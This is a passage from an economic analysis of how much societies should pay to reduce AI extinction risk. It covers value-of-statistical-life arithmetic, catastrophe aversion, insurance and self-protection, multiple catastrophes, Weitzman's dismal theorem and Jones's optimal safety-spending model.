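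For a 1 percent risk that people can pay to remove over a decade, the $100,000 figure is about 18 percent too high. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the VSL itself. But many AI researchers think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels, multiplying the VSL by the risk overstates willingness to pay by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.8, and at 50 percent the result is useless. The corrected amounts are still very large. An average American would give up nearly two-thirds of their consumption for ten years to remove a 10 percent risk.

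If people have a right not to be exposed to the risk, multiplication instead understates the compensation they would need. For a 10 percent risk, it gives 60 percent of consumption, but people with γ = 2 would need 200 percent. Economists cannot use wage studies to check either figure, because no employer offers jobs with a 10 percent chance of death. Estimates for risks this large therefore depend on the assumed shape of the utility function.

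The curve also matters when people are unsure of the risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that p is zero or 20 percent. If they have to decide now, they should use the average of 10 percent, and would give up as much as 37.5 percent of their consumption for life to remove the risk. Averaging the payments for the two cases gives only 27 percent, which is too low.

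## When everyone would die at once

Valuing a 1 percent extinction risk at $100,000 per person means treating a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 1 percent of the population. Jones makes this assumption in *The AI Dilemma*, using a 10 percent risk as his example, and acknowledges that many people feel the two cases differ. If they are right, the highest risk worth accepting from AI may be lower than his model implies.

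The assumption looks reasonable from any one person's position. If 1 percent of people are going to die and nobody knows which, each person has a 1 percent chance of dying, the same as if there were a 1 percent chance that everyone would die together. Someone who cares only about staying alive would pay the same amount to remove either danger, and a government that adds up such payments gets the same total for both. The size of the population then makes no difference to how much risk to accept. It cancels out in the simplest of Jones's models because each extra person adds to both the number who gain from growth and the number who may die.

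American agencies make the same assumption about ordinary hazards. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) points out that standard cost-benefit analysis counts only the expected number of deaths, regardless of whether people die together or separately. An agency that gave disasters extra weight would sometimes choose a measure to prevent a disaster over a road-safety measure that would save more lives on average.

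### What would be lost besides individual lives

If 1 percent of people die, the other 99 percent can raise the orphans, carry on the work and remember the dead, but after an extinction nobody is left to do so. Many people care about things they hope will outlast them, such as their children, their country or an unfinished book. The VSL leaves most of this out, because a roofer who accepts extra pay for a small risk of falling assumes that everything else will go on.

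Caring about one's children does not always make a shared risk worse, however. Suppose that a parent and a child each have a 1 percent chance of dying:

| Outcome | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both die | 0.01% | 1% |
| Only the parent dies | 0.99% | 0 |
| Only the child dies | 0.99% | 0 |

A parent who wants above all that someone in the family survive will find the shared risk a hundred times as bad, while one who most fears outliving the child will prefer it. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example of the second preference in 1968, which Rheinberger and Treich quote. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's risk is one in four however they divide themselves up. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then almost nobody would be left bereaved. The US President and Vice President,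 by contrast, fly separately so that one can take over if the other dies.

Extinction resembles both cases because it would leave no mourners and no successors. The alternative, certain death for 1 percent of Americans, would kill 3.4 million people, while a 1 percent extinction risk leaves a 99 percent chance that nobody dies. Someone could reasonably prefer the extinction risk for that reason. But the family in Schelling's example dies in a world that continues without them, and the argument for flying together is much weaker if nobody else is left.

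### Fairness and aversion to catastrophe

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the risk with the less variable number of deaths when two risks have the same expected number. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) showed that anyone who wants risks spread equally must, other things being equal, have the opposite preference.

Suppose that either one particular person out of two will certainly die, or each faces an independent 50 percent chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but most people would call the second case fairer. It has a 25 percent chance of no deaths, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. If one death is equally bad in either case, the cases differ only when the second leads to no deaths or two. Preferring the fairer case therefore means preferring an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths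 to one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent, which is not true of extinction. It also compares equal risks with unequal ones, whereas in Jones's comparison everyone has the same 1 percent chance of dying in both cases. The two cases differ only in how equal the outcomes are. Extinction leaves everyone in the same position, so a government that cared about equal outcomes could prefer it, which is a reason to doubt that equal outcomes are what matters here.

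Surveys do not show that people generally want governments to be averse to catastrophe. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested Keeney's question and found that a majority were averse to catastrophe. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 people questioned would sacrifice one unidentified person out of 100 rather than expose all 100 to separate risks of 1 in 100. In a later study, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks. In all, Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys about risks to life. Thirteen point to a preference for the more catastrophic risk, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 67 percent of people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20 percent thought the single accident worse.

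These surveys are weak evidence about extinction. The choices were hypothetical, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths. The answers also depend on wording. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78 percent of respondents chose a gamble when the options were stated as deaths, but 72 percent chose the certain outcome when the same options were stated as lives saved. People also struggle to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, which would make them seem tolerant of catastrophes regardless of their values. One of the three results that did show catastrophe aversion came from a study of nuclear accidents. These are closer to an AI catastrophe than road accidents are, because they are rare and individuals can do little to avoid them.

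Some scholars think governments should weight catastrophes more heavily whatever the surveys show. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certain death of 200 people. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. There is no agreed way to quantify the difference. Rheinberger and Treich report that Posner, whose book priced an extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion, also estimated the cost of extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, 560 times as much. For the larger estimate, Posner assumed a population of 12 billion and valued each life at $28 million, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of extinction.

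### Evolution and shared risks

Economists have also asked whether natural selection would have made people more afraid of shared risks. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) surveys this kind of work. Arthur Robson published the basic argument in 1996. Suppose that in each generation every parent has an equal chance of leaving one child or three, counting only one parent per child. If each parent's luck is independent, good and bad luck average out and the population doubles every generation, making it 1,024 times as large after ten generations. If all parents share the same luck, the whole population either triples or stays the same each generation. Typically it triples in five generations out of ten, which makes it only 243 times as large.

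Descendants of people who avoided shared risks should therefore be more common today. In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online discussion list, Hanson (1997) suggested this might explain why people worry more about war, plague or ecological collapse than about car accidents and heart attacks. The effect is greatest when everyone would die. If each person has a separate 1 percent chance of dying young, the population's growth slows by about 1 percent, but a 1 percent chance in every generation that everyone dies together is certain to wipe the population out eventually.

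Later work has made the general prediction less secure. In *On the Biological Foundation of Risk Preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) modelled a population that grows continuously and distinguished shared changes in birth and death rates from disasters that kill many people at once. Robson and Samuelson (2019) explain in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that shared changes in growth rates are harmless in that model. The two results are compatible because they compare the risk with different safe alternatives. A population that is equally likely to triple or stay the same grows more slowly than one that always doubles, but just as fast as one that always multiplies by 1.73, the factor given by averaging the two growth rates. Robson and Samuelson then add differences in age and find that shared risks to death rates can raise a population's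 long-run growth.

These revisions concern populations that survive their bad years. They give no reason to be relaxed about extinction, because no average growth rate makes up for a year in which everyone dies. But the evolutionary argument applies poorly to extinction. Natural selection favours cautious families because they outlive reckless ones, and an AI catastrophe would kill both. At most, people might have inherited a fear of disasters that strike a whole village or tribe, and that fear might extend to larger disasters. This would help to explain the instinct that Jones mentions, but it wouldn't show that the instinct is right or how much people would pay because of it.

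### The Paradox of Doom

One recent argument implies that people who take extinction seriously will do less to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, start from the fact that people give less weight to benefits they may not live to enjoy. Let p be the chance of extinction in any one year and m the background mortality. A selfish person who has no other reason to discount the future multiplies the weight of a benefit by

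(1 − p) × (1 − m)

for each year of waiting. The two risks are then interchangeable. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, births at a yearly rate b make up for individual deaths, and the factor becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − m) × (1 + b).

If births exactly replace deaths, this is simply 1 − p. Having children protects a family line against ordinary deaths, but nothing protects it against extinction. With background mortality of 1 percent a year, a benefit that arrives in 40 years keeps the following share of its weight:

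| Extinction risk per year | Selfish person | Family that replaces itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 64% | 96% |
| 1% | 45% | 67% |
| 5% | 9% | 13% |

People who come to believe in a higher extinction risk should therefore become less patient and invest less in anything whose benefits come slowly. Growiec and Prettner count protection against extinction as one of these investments. They conclude that the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the danger grows, and they offer this as one explanation for why governments neglect pandemics, climate change and AI risk.

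The conclusion depends on assuming that people cannot change p. In the model, no investment lowers the risk, so p only makes people more impatient. Growiec and Prettner recognise that people who believed a measure would reduce the extinction risk could approve it and become more patient at the same time. AI safety spending is meant to be such a measure. In Jones's spending model, impatience is fixed separately and spending reduces p, so people who think the risk is higher have more reason to spend.

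A weaker form of the paradox remains when people can reduce the risk, if the danger returns every year. With an annual risk of p, a constant population and no other reason for discounting, the expected future lasts 1/p years. Permanently cutting p from 1 percent to 0.9 percent lengthens it from 100 years to 111. Cutting p from 5 percent to 4.9 percent lengthens it from 20 years to only 20.4, because people who escape the danger one year will probably die of it soon after. If AI is instead a one-time danger, as Jones assumes, those who survive it are safe, and a cut of 0.1 percentage points saves the same number of expected lives whether the risk was 1 percent or 5 percent.

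The effect is also small at the risks that economists usually consider. A 1 percent risk over a decade is about 0.1 percent a year, which lowers the weight of a benefit 40 years away by only 4 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33 percent a year in experiments on individuals, and rates of around 5 percent in models of whole economies. Ordinary impatience at these rates would discourage long-term investment far more than a 1 percent chance of extinction would.

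### People not yet born

All the amounts so far are based only on people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later, and people disagree about how bad that is. If someone who never exists loses nothing, future people count only to the extent that living people care about them. If it is better for more happy people to exist, losing those future people could be much worse than all the deaths, because there could be so many future generations.

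In the spending paper, Jones lets the reader choose how much future people count by adding a weight for them. A weight of 1 counts them as much as a population the size of today's, which could be the next generation at full value or ten generations at a tenth of their value each. Jones values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American, since a future person has a whole life to lose. A weight of 1 therefore roughly triples what is at stake. In the baseline case, it raises the best level of spending from 15.8 percent of output a year to 29.5 percent. When Jones runs the model millions of times with inputs drawn at random, the average best level rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent.

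Spending keeps rising with the stakes, but more slowly, because the cheapest reductions in risk come first and each further sacrifice of income hurts more. Setting the weight to 10 in the same baseline gives about 49 percent of output, and setting it to 100 gives about 68 percent. At a weight of 100, people would give up two-thirds of their income for a decade to lower the risk by less than half a percentage point, since Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk. Jones calls a weight of 1 modest, but no evidence determines the right weight, and the recommended spending depends heavily on it. Caring about the future can also make a much larger risk worth taking if AI would lengthen lives.

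### The case from present lives alone

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify spending much more than they do on preventing catastrophes without addressing the question of future people. They are writing partly for longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. A policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would keep it for long. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

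Their example is a package of American measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A global catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of up to 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people this saves 181,500 lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021:

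181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

They then discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even without counting any value for future people, foreigners or the special badness of extinction. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

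The package would cost about $1,200 per American over a decade, which is also low enough for simple multiplication to be accurate. That is roughly 0.14 percent of US output a year, about a hundredth of what Jones's baseline recommends. The two results are compatible because Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package is worth its cost, while Jones looks for the point where further spending stops being worthwhile.

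The weakest step is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that might, on the evidence, be ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they have no data on how well the measures work. With their cautious values, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so their assumption leaves little room for error unless the true reduction is closer to 0.5 points.

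The package is also mostly about pandemics, which account for some $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. They show separately that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only made outbreaks like Covid-19 less likely. Most of the budget can therefore be justified without considering human extinction, and the fact that the whole package is worthwhile is little evidence that the AI part is. Taken alone, the AI part looks easier to justify than the whole package. On the same cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. But this cannot show whether $100 billion would also be worth spending, since the first research projects may be the most useful.

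Someone could also object that the value placed on life is too high. Analysts of American health care often use a threshold of $50,000 for each year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley reply that this figure is out of date and has no particular justification. They find that at $100,000 a year, a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $412 billion, just above the cost of the package. At $50,000 it would be worth about $206 billion and the package would fail a cost-benefit test, although they believe many of its individual measures would still pass.

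Longtermists might object that cost-benefit analysis does too little for the future. Shulman and Thornley reply that most of the best measures for protecting future generations already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that the remaining ones add little. In their illustration, either safer laboratory research or a system for detecting new pathogens would alone cut a 1 percent risk to 0.5 percent, but adding the second measure would remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

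The main exception is refuges in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These would save hardly anyone alive today, so counting only present lives would not justify their cost. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what living people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year. Economists often leave such altruism out of cost-benefit analysis because people who care about others' benefits should also care about others' costs, and the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future people would benefit from the refuges without paying for them.

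How much people would pay is unknown, and their views on extinction change easily. In a 2019 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when the researchers asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

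## What insurance reasoning can and cannot say about extinction

Advocates of AI safety spending often call it an insurance premium, meaning a modest regular payment to guard against an unlikely disaster. But safety spending is meant to prevent the disaster. Home insurance doesn't reduce the risk of a fire; it pays the owner after one, when they need the money more than before.

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways of dealing with a possible loss. Market insurance pays compensation after the loss. Self-insurance is anything people do themselves to make the loss smaller. Self-protection makes the loss less likely. *Risk and choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) repeats Ehrlich and Becker's example of self-protection, a burglar alarm. Some precautions, such as driving slowly, make a loss both less likely and less severe.

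Insurance, self-insurance and self-protection can all help against an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors. Suppose that attackers use AI to shut down a country's electricity grid for a month. Insurers could compensate businesses, hospitals with generators would suffer less, and better security at the power companies would have made the attack less likely. If everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. People can't make the loss smaller either, because a measure that leaves survivors has by definition prevented extinction. A refuge, for instance, is self-insurance against catastrophes in general but self-protection against extinction, though it does neither for people outside it.

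People buy fire insurance because money is worth more to them after a fire, but money is worth nothing after an extinction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has a reason to borrow now and promise to repay in eleven years, which is the opposite of insuring. Cook and Graham, in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, find that a rational person typically does not fully insure irreplaceable goods, such as their own life.

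Insurance can also encourage prevention. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) cites Ehrlich and Becker's finding that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance (reducing the size of a possible loss) but can complement self-protection (reducing its probability). An insurer that can observe its customers' precautions will charge careful ones less, so liability insurance could give AI companies a reason to be safer. But insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, or to reward a company for reducing it, because they would never have to pay the claim.

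### AI shares as a hedge

People would survive losing their income to AI, so in principle they could insure against that loss. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) considers whether shares in AI companies could serve as the insurance. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In the model, each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25 percent. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, so AI shares pay most when households are worst off.

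Households therefore pay extra for AI shares, although these are only a partial hedge because households cannot buy stakes in private AI companies or in companies that have not been founded yet. If the chance of a singularity is 1 percent a year and no singularity is lethal, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If one singularity in five kills everyone, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0. The premium on AI shares shrinks because their dividends are of no use to households if everyone dies. Fear of extinction would lower the price of AI shares in this model, so high prices are not a sign that investors fear it.

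Chen then lets the household block AI by giving up 1 percent of its consumption forever. In this version, a singularity that people survive has a 70 percent chance of more than doubling the household's consumption and a 30 percent chance of cutting it by a quarter. The household blocks AI, even though total consumption rises by half in both cases. If it could buy shares in the private companies, it would gain 50 percent in either case and would let AI go ahead. Chen infers that some calls to slow AI may reflect a loss that people cannot insure against.

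This is weak evidence about real households. In a preface, Chen acknowledges that the general result about blocking AI is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The model assigns zero well-being to the dead and negative well-being to everyone alive, so extinction counts as an improvement. Jones's utility function includes the constant ū to prevent this. The household in the example is also extremely cautious, with γ = 10. Without the extinction risk, the gamble is as bad for that household as a certain loss of about 14 percent of its consumption. With γ = 2, it would be as good as a certain gain of 38 percent, and the household would welcome AI.

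Governments could provide the missing insurance. Chen considers a larger singularity in which total consumption rises tenfold but ordinary households lose half of theirs. A 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave those households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if 27 percent of the revenue were wasted. This would be good protection against poverty but would not protect anyone from extinction.

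### When cautious people buy less protection

Risk aversion makes Chen's household block AI, and people often give it as a reason to spend more on AI safety. More risk-averse people do buy more insurance. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that they also spend more on self-insurance, but not always on self-protection.

Suppose that someone has $30,000 and a 75 percent chance of losing $20,000 of it. By paying $10,000, they can reduce that chance to 25 percent:

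| Choice | Money left if no loss occurs | Money left if the loss occurs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | $30,000 (25% chance) | $10,000 (75% chance) | $15,000 |
| Pay $10,000 | $20,000 (75% chance) | $0 (25% chance) | $15,000 |

A person who cares only about the average outcome is indifferent between paying and not paying. A cautious person may refuse to pay, because paying makes the worst case worse. Insurance would pay out in that case, but when self-protection fails, people suffer the loss and have also spent the money. The example scales up one from Gollier and colleagues, who report that when Mao put similar choices to professional risk managers in 1970, most of them disliked the option whose worst case was worse.

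The effect of risk aversion therefore depends on how likely the loss is. In Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example, which uses a quadratic utility function, risk aversion raises spending on self-protection if and only if the probability of loss is below one-half. Jones's function gives a similar pattern. Suppose someone with $100,000 may lose half of it. Reducing the chance of loss by five percentage points saves $2,500 on average. A person with γ = 2 would pay about $4,100 to cut the chance from 10 to 5 percent, but only about $1,300 to cut it from 95 to 90 percent.

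This means that risk aversion has no fixed effect on safety spending. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe with survivors is almost certain may do better to keep the money for afterwards. But most estimates of AI risk are well below 50 percent, so this is not an argument against spending on safety. Gollier and colleagues also explain that when people pay well before the danger arrives, as they would for AI safety, self-protection becomes more like saving, so a taste for precautionary saving increases how much they spend on it.

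Extinction is different because the payment cannot make the worst case worse, so the paradox disappears. If the danger is immediate, people who are more reluctant to gamble with their lives will pay more to reduce it, however likely it is.

But the value of a statistical life already includes this reluctance. The extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs reflects their own fear of dying, so an analyst who adds a premium for risk aversion counts it twice. In the earlier worked example, raising γ from 1 to 2 while keeping the VSL at $10 million even reduces what people would pay to remove a 10 percent extinction risk. Risk aversion alone is therefore not a reason to spend more than the VSL implies.

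### Several catastrophes at once

A government considering paying to reduce the risk from AI also faces pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The usual rule is to act on each threat if the benefit exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this rule can fail when the costs are large, even if the catastrophes are unrelated.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption both today and at that date. With γ = 2, society would pay up to 40 percent to prevent either one alone, so preventing either one alone is worth the cost. But it would pay only 60 percent to prevent both, not 80 percent. After paying 40 percent for the first, it has 60 percent of its consumption left and would give up a third of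 that to prevent the second. A third is less than the 35 percent cost, so the second is not worth preventing.

The same thing can happen with extinction risks. Suppose people face two separate, immediate extinction risks of 10 percent each and have the utility function 7 − 1/c from the earlier worked example. They would pay 37.5 percent of their consumption to remove either risk alone, but only 53 percent to remove both. The table gives total well-being in both examples, assuming that removing each extinction risk costs 30 percent of consumption. Its values can be compared only within a column.

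| Policy | Two losses of half of consumption, 35% each to prevent | Two 10% extinction risks, 30% each to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5.00 | 4.86 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 | 5.01 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 | 4.96 |

In each case the best policy is to prevent only one of the two, and it doesn't matter which. If removing each extinction risk cost 35 percent instead of 30, removing both would be worse than doing nothing, although removing either one alone would still be worth it.

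Martin and Pindyck summarise their general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let w be the most that society would pay to prevent a catastrophe and τ the actual cost, both as shares of consumption. With γ = 2, the benefit and the cost in terms of well-being are

B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1.

Once society has decided to prevent the first catastrophe, preventing the second is worthwhile only if

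B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁.

In the example, the ratio on the left is 1.24, below the hurdle of 1.67 on the right. A more valuable first project therefore raises the hurdle for the second.

Starting with the worst threat and working down the list can lead to the wrong policy. In another of their examples, preventing the largest of three catastrophes is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs a third. Preventing each of the other two is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the largest, and preventing all three would be better still. But the best policy is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the largest. So even if AI is the greatest danger, whether reducing the risk from AI should come first depends on what the reduction costs.

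Greater risk aversion makes society prevent fewer catastrophes here. Suppose there are many small threats, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should prevent 17 of them if γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 2, but only 6 if γ is 4. If γ is high enough, it should prevent just one. If γ is 1, the ordinary rule works, and society can judge each threat separately.

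How much this matters for AI depends on how much is spent. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures would cost about 0.14 percent of output a year, too little to affect the case for anything else. If people gave up Jones's baseline of 15.8 percent, then with γ = 2 they would feel the loss of another dollar about 40 percent more than if they had given up nothing, which would weaken the case for an expensive pandemic programme. Society can also reduce each risk only partly. If the first reductions in each risk are cheap and later ones are expensive, it should do something about every threat but stop sooner on each than if that threat were the only one.

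### Adding lives to the calculation

Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes of 2015 destroy consumption but kill nobody. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, use the VSL to add deaths. They assume that the VSL is seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime and look for the fall in consumption that would be as bad for a person as dying. With γ = 2, the person would have to be left with a share of their consumption equal to

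1 / (1 + 7) = 12.5%,

so death is as bad as losing 87.5 percent of one's consumption. Jones's function gives almost the same answer, six-sevenths or 86 percent, because it uses 6 where Martin and Pindyck use 7.

They can then compare deaths with economic losses. A catastrophe that kills 5 percent of the population at random, roughly like the Spanish flu of 1918–19, is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. One that kills 10 percent is as bad as a 41 percent fall. If the formula still held for the death of everyone, extinction would be as bad as an 87.5 percent fall.

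For their main estimates, Martin and Pindyck set γ at 3 and suppose that pandemics arrive once every 50 years on average and kill about 4 percent of the population. Society would then permanently give up about 10 percent of its consumption to eliminate pandemics, or 18 percent if they came twice as often and economic slumps were also a greater threat. In the first case, the risk of slumps accounts for about 40 percent of the amount, because a further loss hurts people more when a slump has already made them poorer.

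A second danger does not always raise the value of removing the first. In the example with two extinction risks, removing either one is worth 37.5 percent whether or not the other exists. In a spending model like Jones's, other extinction risks slightly reduce the value of AI safety, because people who survive AI may die of something else.

Like all calculations that apply a VSL to very large risks, these estimates can overstate what society would pay. At seven times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this is more than society would pay. Lowering the multiple from 7 to 3 roughly halves the value of avoiding pandemics. Their model also gives living people negative well-being, so faster population growth makes society worse off. They use the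 VSL so that deaths still count as a loss, but they make no such correction for births, so the model is a poor guide to the loss of future generations.

### Risks that seem to justify any price

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe could be unlimited, a result now known as the dismal theorem. People have very little evidence about extreme warming, so they cannot rule out terrible outcomes, and the probability of those outcomes may fall only slowly as they get worse (a "fat-tailed" distribution). If well-being also falls fast enough as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite.

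Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening, made up of a 0.5 percent chance that it halves consumption, a 0.25 percent chance that it leaves a quarter, a 0.125 percent chance that it leaves an eighth, and so on without end. With γ = 2, well-being contains the term −1/c, so each further halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss but is half as likely. Each halving therefore adds about 0.01 to the expected loss, which makes the total infinite. People would give up almost everything they have to escape this 1 percent risk.

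If each halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, the sum would be finite. The result needs both a fat tail and a utility function with no floor. Many economic models use such a function, but it cannot describe death. Martin and Pindyck note in the 2019 paper that treating the dead as people with zero consumption makes each death infinitely bad when γ is above 1. This contradicts the wage studies, which find finite values of a statistical life.

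A floor based on the VSL, which assumes that no outcome is worse than death, removes the problem. In the worked example, a person who dies loses 6 units of well-being a year, so every step beyond the second in the example above is a loss of 6 units, however little consumption is left. The expected loss is then 0.0275 units, and people would give up 2.7 percent of their consumption to remove the risk. Whatever the shape of the tail, removing a 1 percent chance of catastrophe can never be worth more than removing a 1 percent chance of death, which is worth 5.7 percent of consumption in this example.

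Weitzman knew that a limit of this kind would make the answer finite, and he linked it to something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole. But he thought that nobody knows where the limit lies and that the answer may depend heavily on it. In the example above, raising the greatest possible loss tenfold, from 6 units to 60, only about doubles what people would pay, from 2.7 to 5.6 percent. A fatter tail would make the difference larger.

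In the best-known reply, the economist William Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay almost any amount to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything, which societies plainly do not do. Nordhaus accepted that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal, but not that they make ordinary cost-benefit analysis impossible.

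Nordhaus's reply is convincing against unlimited willingness to pay, but Weitzman's worry about the limit on losses applies more strongly to extinction than to climate change. All of the probability of extinction falls on the one outcome where the limit applies, rather than being spread over a tail of worse and worse outcomes. If the limit were raised from 6 units to 60, people would pay 37.5 percent of their consumption to remove a 1 percent extinction risk, up from 5.7 percent.

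## How much to spend on reducing the risk

Safety programmes remove only part of a risk, and each extra dollar probably removes less than the one before. In a 2025 paper, Jones looks for the point at which people should stop spending.

### The model

In Jones's model, a person has income y and first lives through a period of T years, usually ten. During this period they spend x on safety and consume the rest, c = y − x. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or ceases to be a danger. Survivors stop paying for safety and consume all their income for the rest of their lives. If V is the well-being they get from those later years, and β is the discount for having to wait for them, the person chooses x to maximise

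u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V

where p(x) is the extinction risk that remains after spending x. In the model, safety spending neither slows AI nor reduces its benefits.

Another dollar of safety costs the well-being that the dollar would have bought as consumption, u′(c). In return it lowers the risk a little, and the gain is the fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. The person should keep spending until the two are equal:

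u′(c) = −p′(x) × β × V

Jones rearranges this into a formula with three factors. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then

s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × size of risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life here is the value of a person's remaining years, as a multiple of one year's consumption. For a cautious first estimate, Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180:

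0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The same result can be shown in dollars. Suppose each person already spends $1,000 on safety. Spending 1 percent more costs $10. With an elasticity of 0.01, this lowers a 1 percent risk by one ten-thousandth of itself, or one in a million, which is worth $10 at a VSL of $10 million. The extra benefit equals the extra cost, so $1,000 is the right amount to spend. It is 1.8 percent of the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

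The elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, and Jones prints it with a question mark. The economist Danial Lashkari puts two beside it in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, his slides for a meeting in July 2025.

### The baseline result

For the main results, Jones replaces the guess with a curve:

p(x) = (1 − φ)p + φp × e^(−ax)

With no spending, the risk is p. As spending grows without limit, the risk falls towards (1 − φ)p, where φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. In the baseline, p is 1 percent and φ is 0.5, so no amount of money can bring the risk below 0.5 percent.

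The number a determines how quickly the risk falls with spending. Jones sets it using ξ, the effectiveness of spending, which is the fraction of the reducible risk that spending one year's output would remove. At the baseline value of 0.5, spending one year's output halves the reducible risk and lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's output would lower it to 0.625 percent. Someone who spends a share s of income for ten years spends 10s years' output, which multiplies the reducible risk by 0.5^(10s), or e^(−6.93s).

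The other inputs are a curvature γ of 2 and a value of about 122 years of consumption for the life that survivors have left. The model treats output and consumption as the same thing. The best share then satisfies

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

where 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122, before rounding. The left side grows as people use up the cheaper reductions in risk, and the right side shrinks as they have less left to consume. If they spend 10 percent of output, the left side is 2.0 and the right side is 3.4, so they should spend more. If they spend 20 percent, the two sides are 4.0 and 2.7, so they should spend less. The sides are equal at 15.8 percent of output a year. This removes two-thirds of the reducible risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent.

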